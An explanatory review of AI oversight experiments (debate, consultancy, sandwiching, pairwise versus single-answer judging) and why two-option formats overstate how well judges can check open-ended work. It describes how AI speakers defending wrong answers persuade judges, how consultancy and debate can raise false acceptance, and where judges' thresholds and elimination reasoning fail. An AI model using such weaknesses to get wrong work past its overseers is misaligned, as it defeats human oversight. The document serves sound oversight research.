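# Fixed Answer Options and Open-Ended Judging in AI Oversight Experiments

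## How oversight experiments work and why most of them used two answers

An AI oversight experiment tests whether a person, or a weaker AI model, can tell when a stronger model is right. The wider problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, arises because developers train language models largely on human judgments. People rate the model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever rates well. This works as long as the raters can recognise a good answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that once raters can't, the same procedure may teach a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

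The judge, or overseer, is whoever decides whether the stronger model's output is right. Most of the experiments discussed here try to help the judge by using debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI speakers argue against each other, and the judge reads the exchange and decides. Debate relies on the assumption that lies are easier to refute than to tell convincingly, so a speaker would gain little from a claim that its opponent can refute.

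Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge accepts or rejects it. Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a baseline for debate to beat. Their consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, whereas a model in ordinary training on human ratings may well be right more often, so consultancy is a deliberately bad version of that training.

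Much of the work people will eventually want to oversee is open-ended, such as an essay, program, proof or plan that the model writes from scratch. Most oversight experiments have tested narrower, fixed-option tasks, in which the judge picks from a short list of answers (usually two), exactly one of which is labeled "correct".

### Sandwiching

If a model knew more than everyone alive about some subject, an experimenter could help a judge assess its answers, but nobody could check the judge's verdicts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, avoided this problem with sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model by any method except asking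 an expert or reading what experts have written. Experts assess how well the non-experts did only at the end.

Medical advice is the standard example. People with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature, and clinicians then examine the result. If a technique keeps passing such tests, there is some reason to trust it where no expert can judge the result.

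The full design doesn't require fixed options, since clinicians can read free-form advice. But Bowman and colleagues used existing multiple-choice questions in their own experiment, with the answer key in place of the experts. They called this a relaxation and expected researchers to remove it once it became clearer which techniques showed promise. Using an answer key makes experiments much simpler to run but limits them to tasks that have one.

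Debate experiments then reduced the options from four to two, one for each speaker. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) quotes a research agenda from the AI company Anthropic and New York University whose first defining feature is a two-player debate on a two-choice question. To fit the agenda, Radhakrishnan reduced a four-option dataset to two options, and said the effect was unclear. Radhakrishnan guessed that a judge with four options would get fewer questions right but improve more over some of the baselines, because four arguments reveal more of the text than two.

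When there is an answer key, the main measure is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the option labelled correct. Strictly speaking, this measures agreement with the label. Michael and colleagues asked their judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. Their debaters, who had read the source text, rated that answer as arguable or wrong about 13% of the time. Michael and colleagues put the realistic ceiling on judge accuracy at roughly 92.5%.

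### A model case: debating stories the judge cannot read

The experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is a nearly pure example of the format. Its questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built from passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each question has four possible answers and was written by someone who had read the whole passage. Readers under a tight time limit could answer only about half of the questions, while human accuracy without that limit was 93.5%.

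Khan and colleagues kept only the questions about science-fiction stories, most of them from the 1950s to the 1970s, so that general knowledge would not help. Every unhurried reader had to have answered the question correctly and rated it answerable and unambiguous, and fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds with the text could have answered it correctly. Of the three wrong answers to each question, they kept only the "best distractor", the one that earlier readers had picked out as the most tempting. For the human experiments, they also removed by hand any questions that no longer made sense with two options, such as those with an "all of the above" answer.

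The judge in this experiment sees the question and the two answers but never the story. Two copies of a language model, both with the full text, each defend one answer. They write at the same time in each of three rounds and read each other's speeches between rounds. Each speech is limited to 150 words, or 300 for a consultant, who has no opponent, so that the judge reads about the same amount either way. Speakers can quote from the story, and a simple program marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly, apart from punctuation and capitalization. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. To make the speeches persuasive, the experimenters had GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, write 16 drafts of each one, and a copy of the model that had not seen the story picked the draft most likely to persuade the judge.

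Accuracy in consultancy needs a word of explanation, because the judge doesn't know whether the consultant is defending the right answer. Khan and colleagues averaged the two cases:

consultancy accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant defends the correct answer + accuracy when the consultant defends the wrong one)

A judge who believed every consultant would score 100% in one case and 0% in the other, or 50% overall.

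The human trials ran between November 2023 and January 2024. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The "naive" judges in the first row read only the question and the two answers.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only (naive) | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy, by 22 percentage points for models and 10 for people. A model judge under consultancy was barely more accurate than one that believed everything it read, while a model judge that could read the whole story reached 92.5%. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate closed about 60% of the gap between naive accuracy and full-text accuracy, a measure called the performance gap recovered.

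They also varied how persuasive the speakers were. Judge accuracy rose as debaters got better at winning, but fell as consultants did. In debates, the extra skill helped the speaker with the correct answer more than it helped the opponent. The human judges' mistakes were consistent with these results. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent is there to bring out such evidence, and the most common problem, found in 67% of the mistaken verdicts, was that the speaker with the correct answer chose poor quotations.

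Much of the benefit seems to come from the quotations rather than the arguing. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did worse when speakers could argue but not use verified quotations, and did better when speakers could only quote than when they could do both. They still kept the arguments, since that is closer to how people use language models, but they expected useful versions of debate to rest on evidence that the judge can verify. Without such evidence, a speaker defending the wrong answer could invent a different story.

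The hidden text mattered as well. In earlier trials, the same team had used GPT-4 for both speakers and judge on ten ordinary question sets with no hidden text, and debate did worse on nine of the ten than simply asking the model. Having the weaker Claude 2 judge GPT-4 debaters didn't help either on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The 76% and 88% therefore apply to a setting in which the speakers hold a document that the judge lacks and can prove what is in it. The models tested are also now several generations old, so the figures are best treated as historical.

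### What came before

In the earliest of these experiments on QuALITY, arguments did not help judges choose the correct answer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for the correct answer and for one wrong answer, and gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with the passage to choose between them. The workers did best when they saw only excerpts the writers had selected, without arguments, much as Khan's model judges later did. Perhaps judges needed to see the arguments rebutted, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and raised the time limit to five minutes. Under the milder of two incentives to abstain when unsure, judges were right 74.8% of the time with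 only the passage and excerpts, and 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments added, a difference too small to mean much.

Bowman and colleagues tested a simpler method than debate and kept all four answer options. Their participants chatted freely with an unreliable AI assistant while answering questions from MMLU and, under a five-minute limit, from QuALITY. On MMLU, people alone got 57% right, the model at its best got 66%, and the two together got 75%. On QuALITY the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. These results come from four people per task, after the experimenters excluded one unusually strong performer from each group of five, so they show little more than that sandwiching can work in practice. Some participants made use of the listed options by asking the assistant about each one separately, as a true-or-false question, and restarting the conversation in between to catch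 it contradicting itself. Bowman and colleagues listed unambiguous multiple-choice questions among the unrealistic features of their experiment.

Michael and colleagues reported the first positive result for debate on this material. Their speakers were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. The judge could not see the story and decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. This experiment differed from the earlier ones with null results in having practised speakers, more rounds and a judge with no access to the passage, so it can't show which of these changes led to the positive result.

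The scoring in that experiment accounted for effort as well as accuracy. A judge who chose to continue *t* times and then gave the answer labelled correct a probability of *p* received log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t* points. Answering 50/50 at the start would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so by this measure judges of consultancies did worse on average than if they had answered 50/50 immediately.

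Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 was the speaker, with judges right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. One reason was that GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant did this, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. Khan and colleagues then set out to make model speakers more persuasive.

### The format in 2026

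Some groups have since begun to train debaters on free-form answers, but choosing between two given answers is still a normal way to test a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested judges this way, with 507 human judges across five conditions and more than 75,000 verdicts from AI models.

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements on ten scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research into such flights and then dropped the idea as unworkable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds, in turns of at most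 100 words. No debater or consultant had a text that was hidden from the judge. Each human judge chose a statement, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then chose again. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, for instance that nobody has ever built a working supersonic aircraft.

The table gives accuracy before and after the procedure. The last column is the probability of a change at least that large if the procedure made no difference, adjusted for the number of tests.

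| Judge and procedure | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

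After debate, 19 of the 92 human judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way, which is hard to explain by random switching. Most of the gain came from judges who started with the mistaken general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Overall accuracy after debate was 57.6%, which is within sampling error of a coin flip for 92 judges, so the evidence that debate moved people in the right direction is stronger than the evidence that it made them reliable. Consultancy was arguably worse than doing nothing, because it left accuracy about where it was and raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

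The results for model judges are harder to interpret because most of the models already knew most of the facts, and a judge that starts at 92% accuracy has little room to improve. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic beforehand, which lowered starting accuracy to around 50%. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro by seven to ten points but barely helped GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. The "do not" in the title is a bit too strong for this result, though "mostly do not" would be fair. The result agrees with Kenton and colleagues, who found in 2024 that debate offers little over direct answering when no text is hidden from the judge. Both the human and the model results are also less certain because the experimenters wrote the statements themselves and no specialist checked them.

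### What two answers give the experimenter

The two-answer format has these conveniences:

- The judge chooses between answers and never has to check one on its own.
- One of the answers on offer is always correct.
- Guessing scores 50%, which gives the experimenter a simple baseline.
- A plausible wrong answer is ready before the experiment starts.
- Each speaker has a fixed side to argue.
- Every verdict is either right or wrong, so scoring is a matter of counting.

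## Choosing between two answers is easier than judging one alone

Suppose someone asks a model for a whole number between 2 and 100 that divides 8,633. There are two correct answers, 89 and 97. A judge who is shown 89 and 90 can pick 89 without doing the division, because 90 is even and can't divide an odd number. If the judge is shown only 89, they have to do the division.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe the difference in terms of sets. Let *A* be the set of all correct answers to a question, here {89, 97}. Judging a free-form response means deciding whether it belongs to *A*. In a fixed-option task, the judge is given one member of *A* and one or more answers outside it, and only has to tell them apart. It can do this by ruling out the wrong answers, even if it doesn't know why the remaining one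 is right. The paper is about tests of what models know, but the distinction applies equally to a judge.

Checking a single answer is at least as hard as choosing between answers, because a judge who could reliably check any answer could check every option and take the one that passes. Being able to choose doesn't mean a judge can check, because choosing relies on a guarantee that one of the options is correct. Without that guarantee, both options could be wrong, so picking one doesn't settle whether to accept it.

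How hard it is to check whether an answer belongs to *A* depends less on the size of *A* than on how clear the rule for belonging is. Chandak and colleagues point out that "name an odd number" has endless correct responses, and anyone can check one. There is no such rule for deciding whether an essay is sound or a plan is workable.

On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, the model Qwen2.5-7B did much better when it could see a list of options than when it had to write its own answer. In 85% of the mismatches between the two tests, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce a right answer. When it had to mark each option true or false separately, its score fell to about 50%, close to the 52% it got by writing answers. That drop exaggerates the difficulty of a single verdict, though, because the model got credit for a problem only if all its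 verdicts were correct. With four options and independent errors, verdicts that were each 84% accurate would produce a score of about 50%.

### The signal-detection account

Signal detection theory gives a cleaner estimate of the difference. Psychologists use it in experiments where, for example, an observer tries to spot a faint light. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* presents it as a way to estimate how well the observer can tell whether the light is there separately from how inclined the observer is to say "yes".

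To apply it to a judge, suppose the judge's impression of an answer is a single number. Impressions of wrong answers follow a bell curve centered on 0, and impressions of right answers follow a bell curve of the same width centered on a higher value, *d*′ (pronounced "dee prime"). The unit is the standard deviation of either curve. A judge with a higher *d*′ is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge with a *d*′ of 0 can't tell them apart at all.

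A judge who sees one answer needs a threshold, and accepts the answer if the impression is above it. Let *H* be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones, which is the rate of false acceptance. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard estimates:

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, and *c*, the criterion, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two curves. When *c* is 0, the judge is unbiased and the threshold lies *d*′/2 from the centre of each curve. The verdict is then right with probability Φ(*d*′/2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

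A judge who sees two answers can pick the one that makes the better impression. The difference between the two impressions averages *d*′. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent impressions add. The choice is therefore right with probability Φ(*d*′/√2).

| *d*′ | Choice between two | Unbiased verdict on one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 69% |
| 2 | 92% | 84% |
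| 3 | 98% | 93% |

Each row describes one judge with one level of ability, so the gap between the columns comes entirely from the format.

The right-hand column is also a best case, because it assumes the judge's threshold is ideal. When half the answers are right, accuracy is 0.5 + (*H* − *F*)/2, according to a University of Birmingham teaching note. A judge with a *d*′ of 1 whose threshold is so lenient that they accept 90% of wrong answers will accept about 99% of right ones, for an accuracy of 54%. The same judge would still choose correctly between two answers 76% of the time, because choosing doesn't require a threshold.

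AI judges tend to be lenient. Chandak and colleagues asked models to grade free-form answers without a reference answer, and for the strongest graders (DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini), more than 80% of the errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. A judge's threshold for accepting an answer may also shift for bad reasons. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes that a longer display of apparently careful work makes an AI overseer more inclined to reject a recommendation, without necessarily making it worse at telling flawed recommendations from sound ones.

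The second advantage of choosing is that anything affecting both answers equally cancels out, such as clumsy notation they share or the judge's generous mood. If the noise in the two impressions has correlation *ρ*, the choice is right with probability Φ(*d*′/√(2(1 − *ρ*))). At a *d*′ of 1 and a correlation of one half, that is 84%, while the unbiased verdict on a single answer stays at 69%. The correlation could also be negative, if whatever makes one answer look better makes the other look worse. The advantage of choosing then shrinks, and it disappears at a correlation of −1. Debate may well lower the correlation, since a good speech for one answer usually attacks the other.

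### Checking and using the formulas

The model predicts people's accuracy fairly well. *Executive function and high ambiguity perceptual discrimination contribute to individual differences* tested recognition memory in both formats. Younger adults got 84% right in forced choice, from which the model predicts 76% accuracy for unbiased yes/no verdicts. In the yes/no test, they had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 35%, which gives 72.5% accuracy if both kinds of item are equally common.

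The formula for choices also works in reverse. Memory researchers use it to estimate sensitivity from a forced-choice score, as in *Retrieval tasks differentially influence memory for object features*:

*d*′ = √2 × z(share correct)

Applying this to the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment gives a rough estimate of how much the two-answer format raised their accuracy. Their 88% accuracy under debate corresponds to about 80% for unbiased verdicts on single answers, and their 78% under consultancy corresponds to about 71%. Debate's lead shrinks only from ten points to nine, because judges in both conditions could see both answers. The format therefore seems to inflate accuracy much more than it inflates the lead of one procedure over another.

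That conclusion holds only if debate is just as informative when the judge sees a single answer, and if the judge sets the threshold correctly. Either condition may fail in open-ended work.

The model also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* notes that this assumption often fails in yes/no detection, where impressions tend to vary more when the signal is present. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies a version with unequal widths to language models. With AI outputs, the wrong answers could easily vary more, since some are absurd and others are nearly right. The formula for choices still works when the widths differ, because it depends only on the sum of the two variances. The formula for single verdicts needs more changes, because the best threshold is no longer at the midpoint.

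The model also assumes that the judge has no preference for the first or second position. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* describes this position bias as the forced-choice counterpart of a badly placed threshold. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) shows that the bias makes observers look better than they are when the signal is in the favoured position, and worse when it is in the other. An experimenter can correct for much of this bias by showing each pair in both orders, which is easier than working out where a judge's threshold should be.

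### Comparing and scoring with AI judges

AI judges often do better when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested both methods on 7,000 pairs of answers. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and each answer had an existing quality score that the study treated as correct. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100 in one condition, and in the other it saw both answers and named the better one or declared a tie.

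| | Scored separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy when there was no tie | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Effective accuracy (a tie counts as half right) | 60.5% | 80.6% |

Most of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so answers of different quality often got the same number. When it compared two answers that it had scored equally but that differed in quality, it almost always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't record. The overall figures are a little inflated, because 500 of the pairs matched a normal answer with a deliberately unhelpful one.

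Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, found a smaller advantage on a very different task. Two Gemini models read descriptions of what happened in a simulated moon landing and either scored each one from 0 to 10 or compared two directly. Yu checked the results against the simulator's reward. Comparing was more accurate by 8.2 points for the weaker judge and 9.9 for the stronger one. About half the pairs tied when scored. The stronger judge used the scale particularly badly, giving 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0.

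Even the direct comparisons were right only about 66% of the time, though this understates the judges' ability. Both judges were essentially perfect when exactly one lander had crashed. They did much worse on landers that ran out of time, most of which were already standing still on both legs. These got no landing bonus in the simulator because their engines were still firing slightly, a condition missing from the judges' instructions.

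Both experiments compared a choice with separate scores, not with an accept-or-reject verdict. The experimenter picks a winner from separate scores by taking the higher one, which needs no threshold and is equivalent to a choice in the signal-detection model. If the scores had captured the judge's full impression, comparing could have done better only by cancelling noise that the two answers shared. So choosing did better mainly because the scores were coarse, and perhaps partly because comparing cancelled shared noise. Its advantage over an accept-or-reject verdict would also include any errors caused by a badly placed threshold.

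Much of the variation in scores could cancel out when a judge compares two answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's main test, 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, and only 26% was between answers to the same prompt. Some of the variation between prompts reflects real differences in quality, but none of it helps a judge choose between the two answers.

### When comparing doesn't help

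Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, did include a threshold, counting a score of 6 or more out of 10 as "accept". They had GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, assess papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. In one condition, the model read an abstract and rated the paper from 1 to 10. In another, it compared abstracts two at a time, and Huang and Zhou converted the results into Elo ratings (the system used in chess), rescaled to run from 1 to 10.

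Direct rating and Elo ranked a sample of 232 papers about equally well: their scores correlated with human scores at 0.42 and 0.41, respectively. But direct rating rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo rejected 66.4%. Direct rating rejected so few because 97% of its ratings fell between 6 and 8.

Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions, moving each method's threshold until it rejected the same share of papers as the human scores did. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Direct rating rose from 0.004 to 0.112, overtaking Elo at 0.079, and needed about a quarter as many calls to the model. The earlier advantage of comparing came from where its scores fell relative to the threshold, which was partly a result of the rescaling.

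This fits the signal-detection account, in which a bad threshold can ruin the verdicts of a judge who discriminates well. But it also suggests that comparing won't always reveal differences that scoring misses. This may be because Landesberg and Yu used pairs with a shared prompt or starting point, whereas two unrelated papers have much less in common to cancel out. It is also hard to draw strong conclusions from a judge this weak. Neither method was as accurate as rejecting every paper, and a single human reviewer had a kappa of 0.341. In practice, someone choosing a threshold for new papers would also have to estimate how many deserve rejection.

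Landesberg's results were also mixed. In two small tests with four answers to each prompt, scoring did better than comparing every pair. Landesberg also cites *The Comparative Trap* (2025), in which Hawon Jeong and colleagues found that pairwise comparison amplified the biased preferences of AI judges. The qualities two answers share cancel out in a comparison, so the judge chooses by the remaining differences, which are sometimes length or a confident tone.

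Close pairs remain hard to judge in any format. Direct comparison in Landesberg's test was right 94.1% of the time when the difference in quality was large and 66.3% when it was small. Yu's judges were near chance on almost-tied landings whether they compared, ranked or scored. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) explains why this is expected under the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn comparisons into a ranking. If two texts have strengths *a* and *b*, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). The stronger text therefore has a 95% chance of winning when the gap is 3 and only 55% when it is 0.2.

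Six AI judges compared pairs from a set of 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand, judging each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini picked the same text both times for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the ranking, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. When its choice changed with the order, it nearly always picked the text shown first, though with a second set of texts, student essays, it nearly always picked the one shown second.

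Brocai and Becker argue that mistakes on close pairs matter little when ranking many texts, because swapping two texts of nearly equal quality barely changes the ranking. That seems right for ranking, but it is less reassuring for oversight, because a judge most needs help when a wrong answer looks about as good as the right one, as with Khan and colleagues' tempting distractors.

### Whether the better answer is good enough

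A choice between two answers depends only on the difference in their quality, so making both worse by the same amount doesn't change the choice. The judge doesn't need to assess what the answers share, which makes choosing easier but also means the judge can miss a shared flaw. If two programs have the same security hole, the judge can correctly pick the better one without noticing the hole.

Turning many comparisons into a score doesn't solve this. Huang and Zhou's rescaling gave the lowest-rated paper a 1 and the highest-rated a 10, and it would have done so even if all the papers had been terrible. To know how good a paper with a 10 is, someone still has to judge at least a few of the papers on their own merits.

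Yu trained a simulated lander using only an AI judge's rankings of its attempts. Early in training, almost every attempt crashes, so the judge mostly picks the better of two crashes. In the first trial, the descriptions left out the lander's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, and the lander crashed every time in all five runs. After Yu added those details, it landed in 27% of attempts, compared with 92% when the comparisons came from the true objective. The judge was still right only 53% of the time on nearly tied crashes.

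Knowing which of two crashes was better helps with training, because it shows which way to improve. But it doesn't help someone decide whether the lander is ready to fly. That decision requires a threshold for what is good enough, as does deciding whether to run a program or follow a plan. A judge in a fixed-option task never has to set such a threshold.

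## When a correct answer is always among the options

The judge picked 89 over 90 as a divisor of 8,633 only because 90 is even, which relied on one of the two being right. If the options had been 87 and 90, the same judge would have ruled out 90 and accepted 87, which is also wrong.

Any fixed-option task with two answers allows this kind of elimination. Because exactly one answer is right, proof that B is wrong is also proof that A is right, and weaker evidence against B supports A to the same degree. Speakers in a debate can use this as well as the judge. A speaker defending A can win by pointing out the flaw in B, without giving any direct reason to believe A.

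Free-form answers can both be right, like two different programs that work, or both be wrong, like two different plans that fail. Suppose two models write answers A and B, each with a 40% chance of being right, and the judge then learns for certain that B is wrong. The table compares a fixed-option task with two versions of this case. The last column uses invented numbers for models that tend to fail on the same questions, but each answer still has a 40% chance of being right overall.

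| | Fixed options | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0% | 16% | 30% |
| Only A right | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| Only B right | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 0% | 36% | 50% |
| Chance that A is right once B is refuted | 100% | 40% | 17% |

With independent errors, refuting B leaves A exactly where it was. With shared errors, it makes A look worse, because B's failure is a sign that the question was hard for both models. In general, if each answer is right with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between A being right and B being right, then

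P(A is right, given that B is wrong) = *p* × (1 − *ρ*)

The fixed-option task is the extreme case, with *p* = 0.5 and *ρ* = −1, which gives a probability of 1.

With some free-form questions, refuting one answer supports the other without proving it. If a math problem has only one correct answer and the two models give different answers, A and B, at most one is right. If each has a 40% chance of being right, there is a 20% chance that both are wrong. Refuting B then raises A's chance to 67%, so a judge who took this as proof of A would be wrong a third of the time.

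Speakers can share errors even when they are different models. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Debate experiments usually use two copies of one model, which presumably share even more errors.

### What happened when both solutions could be wrong

*Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, February 2026) removed the guarantee that one of the options is correct. Debaters wrote their own solutions and argued for them, and the judge could call both right, both wrong, or only one right. The tasks came from BigCodeBench+, a repaired set of Python programming tasks in which a test suite decides whether a program is correct, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example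 grids and applies it to a new one. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge.

After writing their solutions, the speakers gave two rounds of simultaneous speeches. In the consultancy version, each speaker defended a solution without interacting with the other, and in a third version the judge saw only the solutions. The experimenters also ran versions with a single solution. In the debate condition of these versions, a critic discussed the solution with its author.

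Judges' verdicts were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. Strong models' solutions helped the judges, but the speeches generally added little, since judges who saw only the solutions did as well or better in nearly every condition.

The worst result came from the GPT-5 models on code, with two solutions. Judges accepted 30% of wrong solutions when they saw the solutions alone, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, judges were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Consultancy changed 4.6% of the verdicts judges gave when they saw the solutions alone. Debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes made accuracy worse. But both solutions were right in 82% of the code rounds, so both were wrong in at most 18%.

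The ARC-AGI results give a rough idea of how strongly the speakers' errors were correlated. Elasky and Nakasako put the debaters' accuracy on these puzzles at 44–48%, and both GPT-5-mini solutions were right in 44% of rounds. If each was right 48% of the time and their errors were independent, both would have been right in only 23% of rounds. Using the same 48% figure and the observed overlap, if one solution were refuted, the other would have about an 8% chance of being right.

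Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident speakers answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Such a judge would be reasoning by elimination even though both speakers can be wrong. This is probably not the whole explanation. A judge who always picked exactly one winner would accept half of the solutions in a both-wrong round, so if the 90% counts each solution separately, the judge must often have accepted both. Elasky and Nakasako also mention preliminary signs that judges lean towards calling both speakers right, which fits the 90% better. On the code tasks, this habit would rarely have led to a wrong verdict, since "both right" was correct 82% of the time.

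### Faulty tests and better speeches

The 90% figure needs a further correction. Three months later, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) attributed it to faulty task descriptions and tests, no longer to debate itself. One task called for a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates. January 1 to January 10 should then give ten entries, but the test checked for nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted both, but the test suite failed them. Another test required three files with the same name in one folder, which no file system allows. In some of the "both-wrong" cases, therefore, both programs were fine and the judge was right to accept them.

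It is hard to know how much of the result this explains. The February post says the experiment used a first repaired version of the benchmark, while the May paper describes the same results as coming from the original. Either version may have contained many faults. The first repair found 171 tasks with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous descriptions, and a later, mostly automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

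Faulty tests also affected every format, so they alone don't explain why judges accepted three times as many "wrong" programs after debate. Debate may have correctly convinced judges that some of these programs were sound, but that wouldn't explain why it also did worse on ARC-AGI, which has no test suite. With two solutions, debate was significantly less accurate than consultancy in six of eight comparisons. Only four of the eight were on code, so at least two of the losses came from ARC-AGI. The finding that debate didn't help is therefore better supported than the 90% figure.

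Debate won in only one condition, ARC-AGI with a single GPT-5-mini solution and a critic. When each speaker gave the first version of a speech it wrote, judges were right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. When each speaker drafted four versions and used the highest-scoring one, judges' accuracy rose to 80.1% after debate and fell to 75.0% after consultancy. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Judges saw only one solution and had no others to eliminate, so this gain didn't depend on a correct answer being present.

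Elasky and Nakasako took this as a hint that training debaters could help, but called the idea speculative. Choosing among four speeches can't improve the solution the speeches are about, and on code the same selection helped consultancy slightly more than debate. The judges were small models even by the standards of the time, and nobody had trained them to judge debates. With stronger models and one critic per solution, the same group found in May that debate helped some judges reject wrong answers.

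### Taking the correct option away

Removing the correct option from an ordinary multiple-choice question tests more directly how much a model relies on the guarantee of a correct answer. People have trouble with this too. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare it to a police lineup, where witnesses tend to pick somebody even when they should pick nobody.

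Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of the experiment in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every ordering of the options, then replaced the correct option with "none of the above". GPT-4o chose the new option 60–69% of the time, and Llama 3 70B did so 23–31% of the time. When GPT-4o judged the original options one at a time as true or false, it accepted 20–30% of the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues proposed that a model may pick whichever option seems least wrong, without treating the others as false. If so, elimination is even easier than it looks, because the judge never has to refute any option completely. These models are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

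Tam and colleagues ran a similar test on 28 models using questions from MMLU. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions and 35.0% when "none of the above" was correct. The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. Their explanation is that a model can work out the answer to a math problem first and then find that it isn't on the list, whereas in ethics it tends to weigh the options against each other. This explanation is discouraging for open-ended oversight, because a judge usually can't work out the right essay or plan first and then check whether it is among the options.

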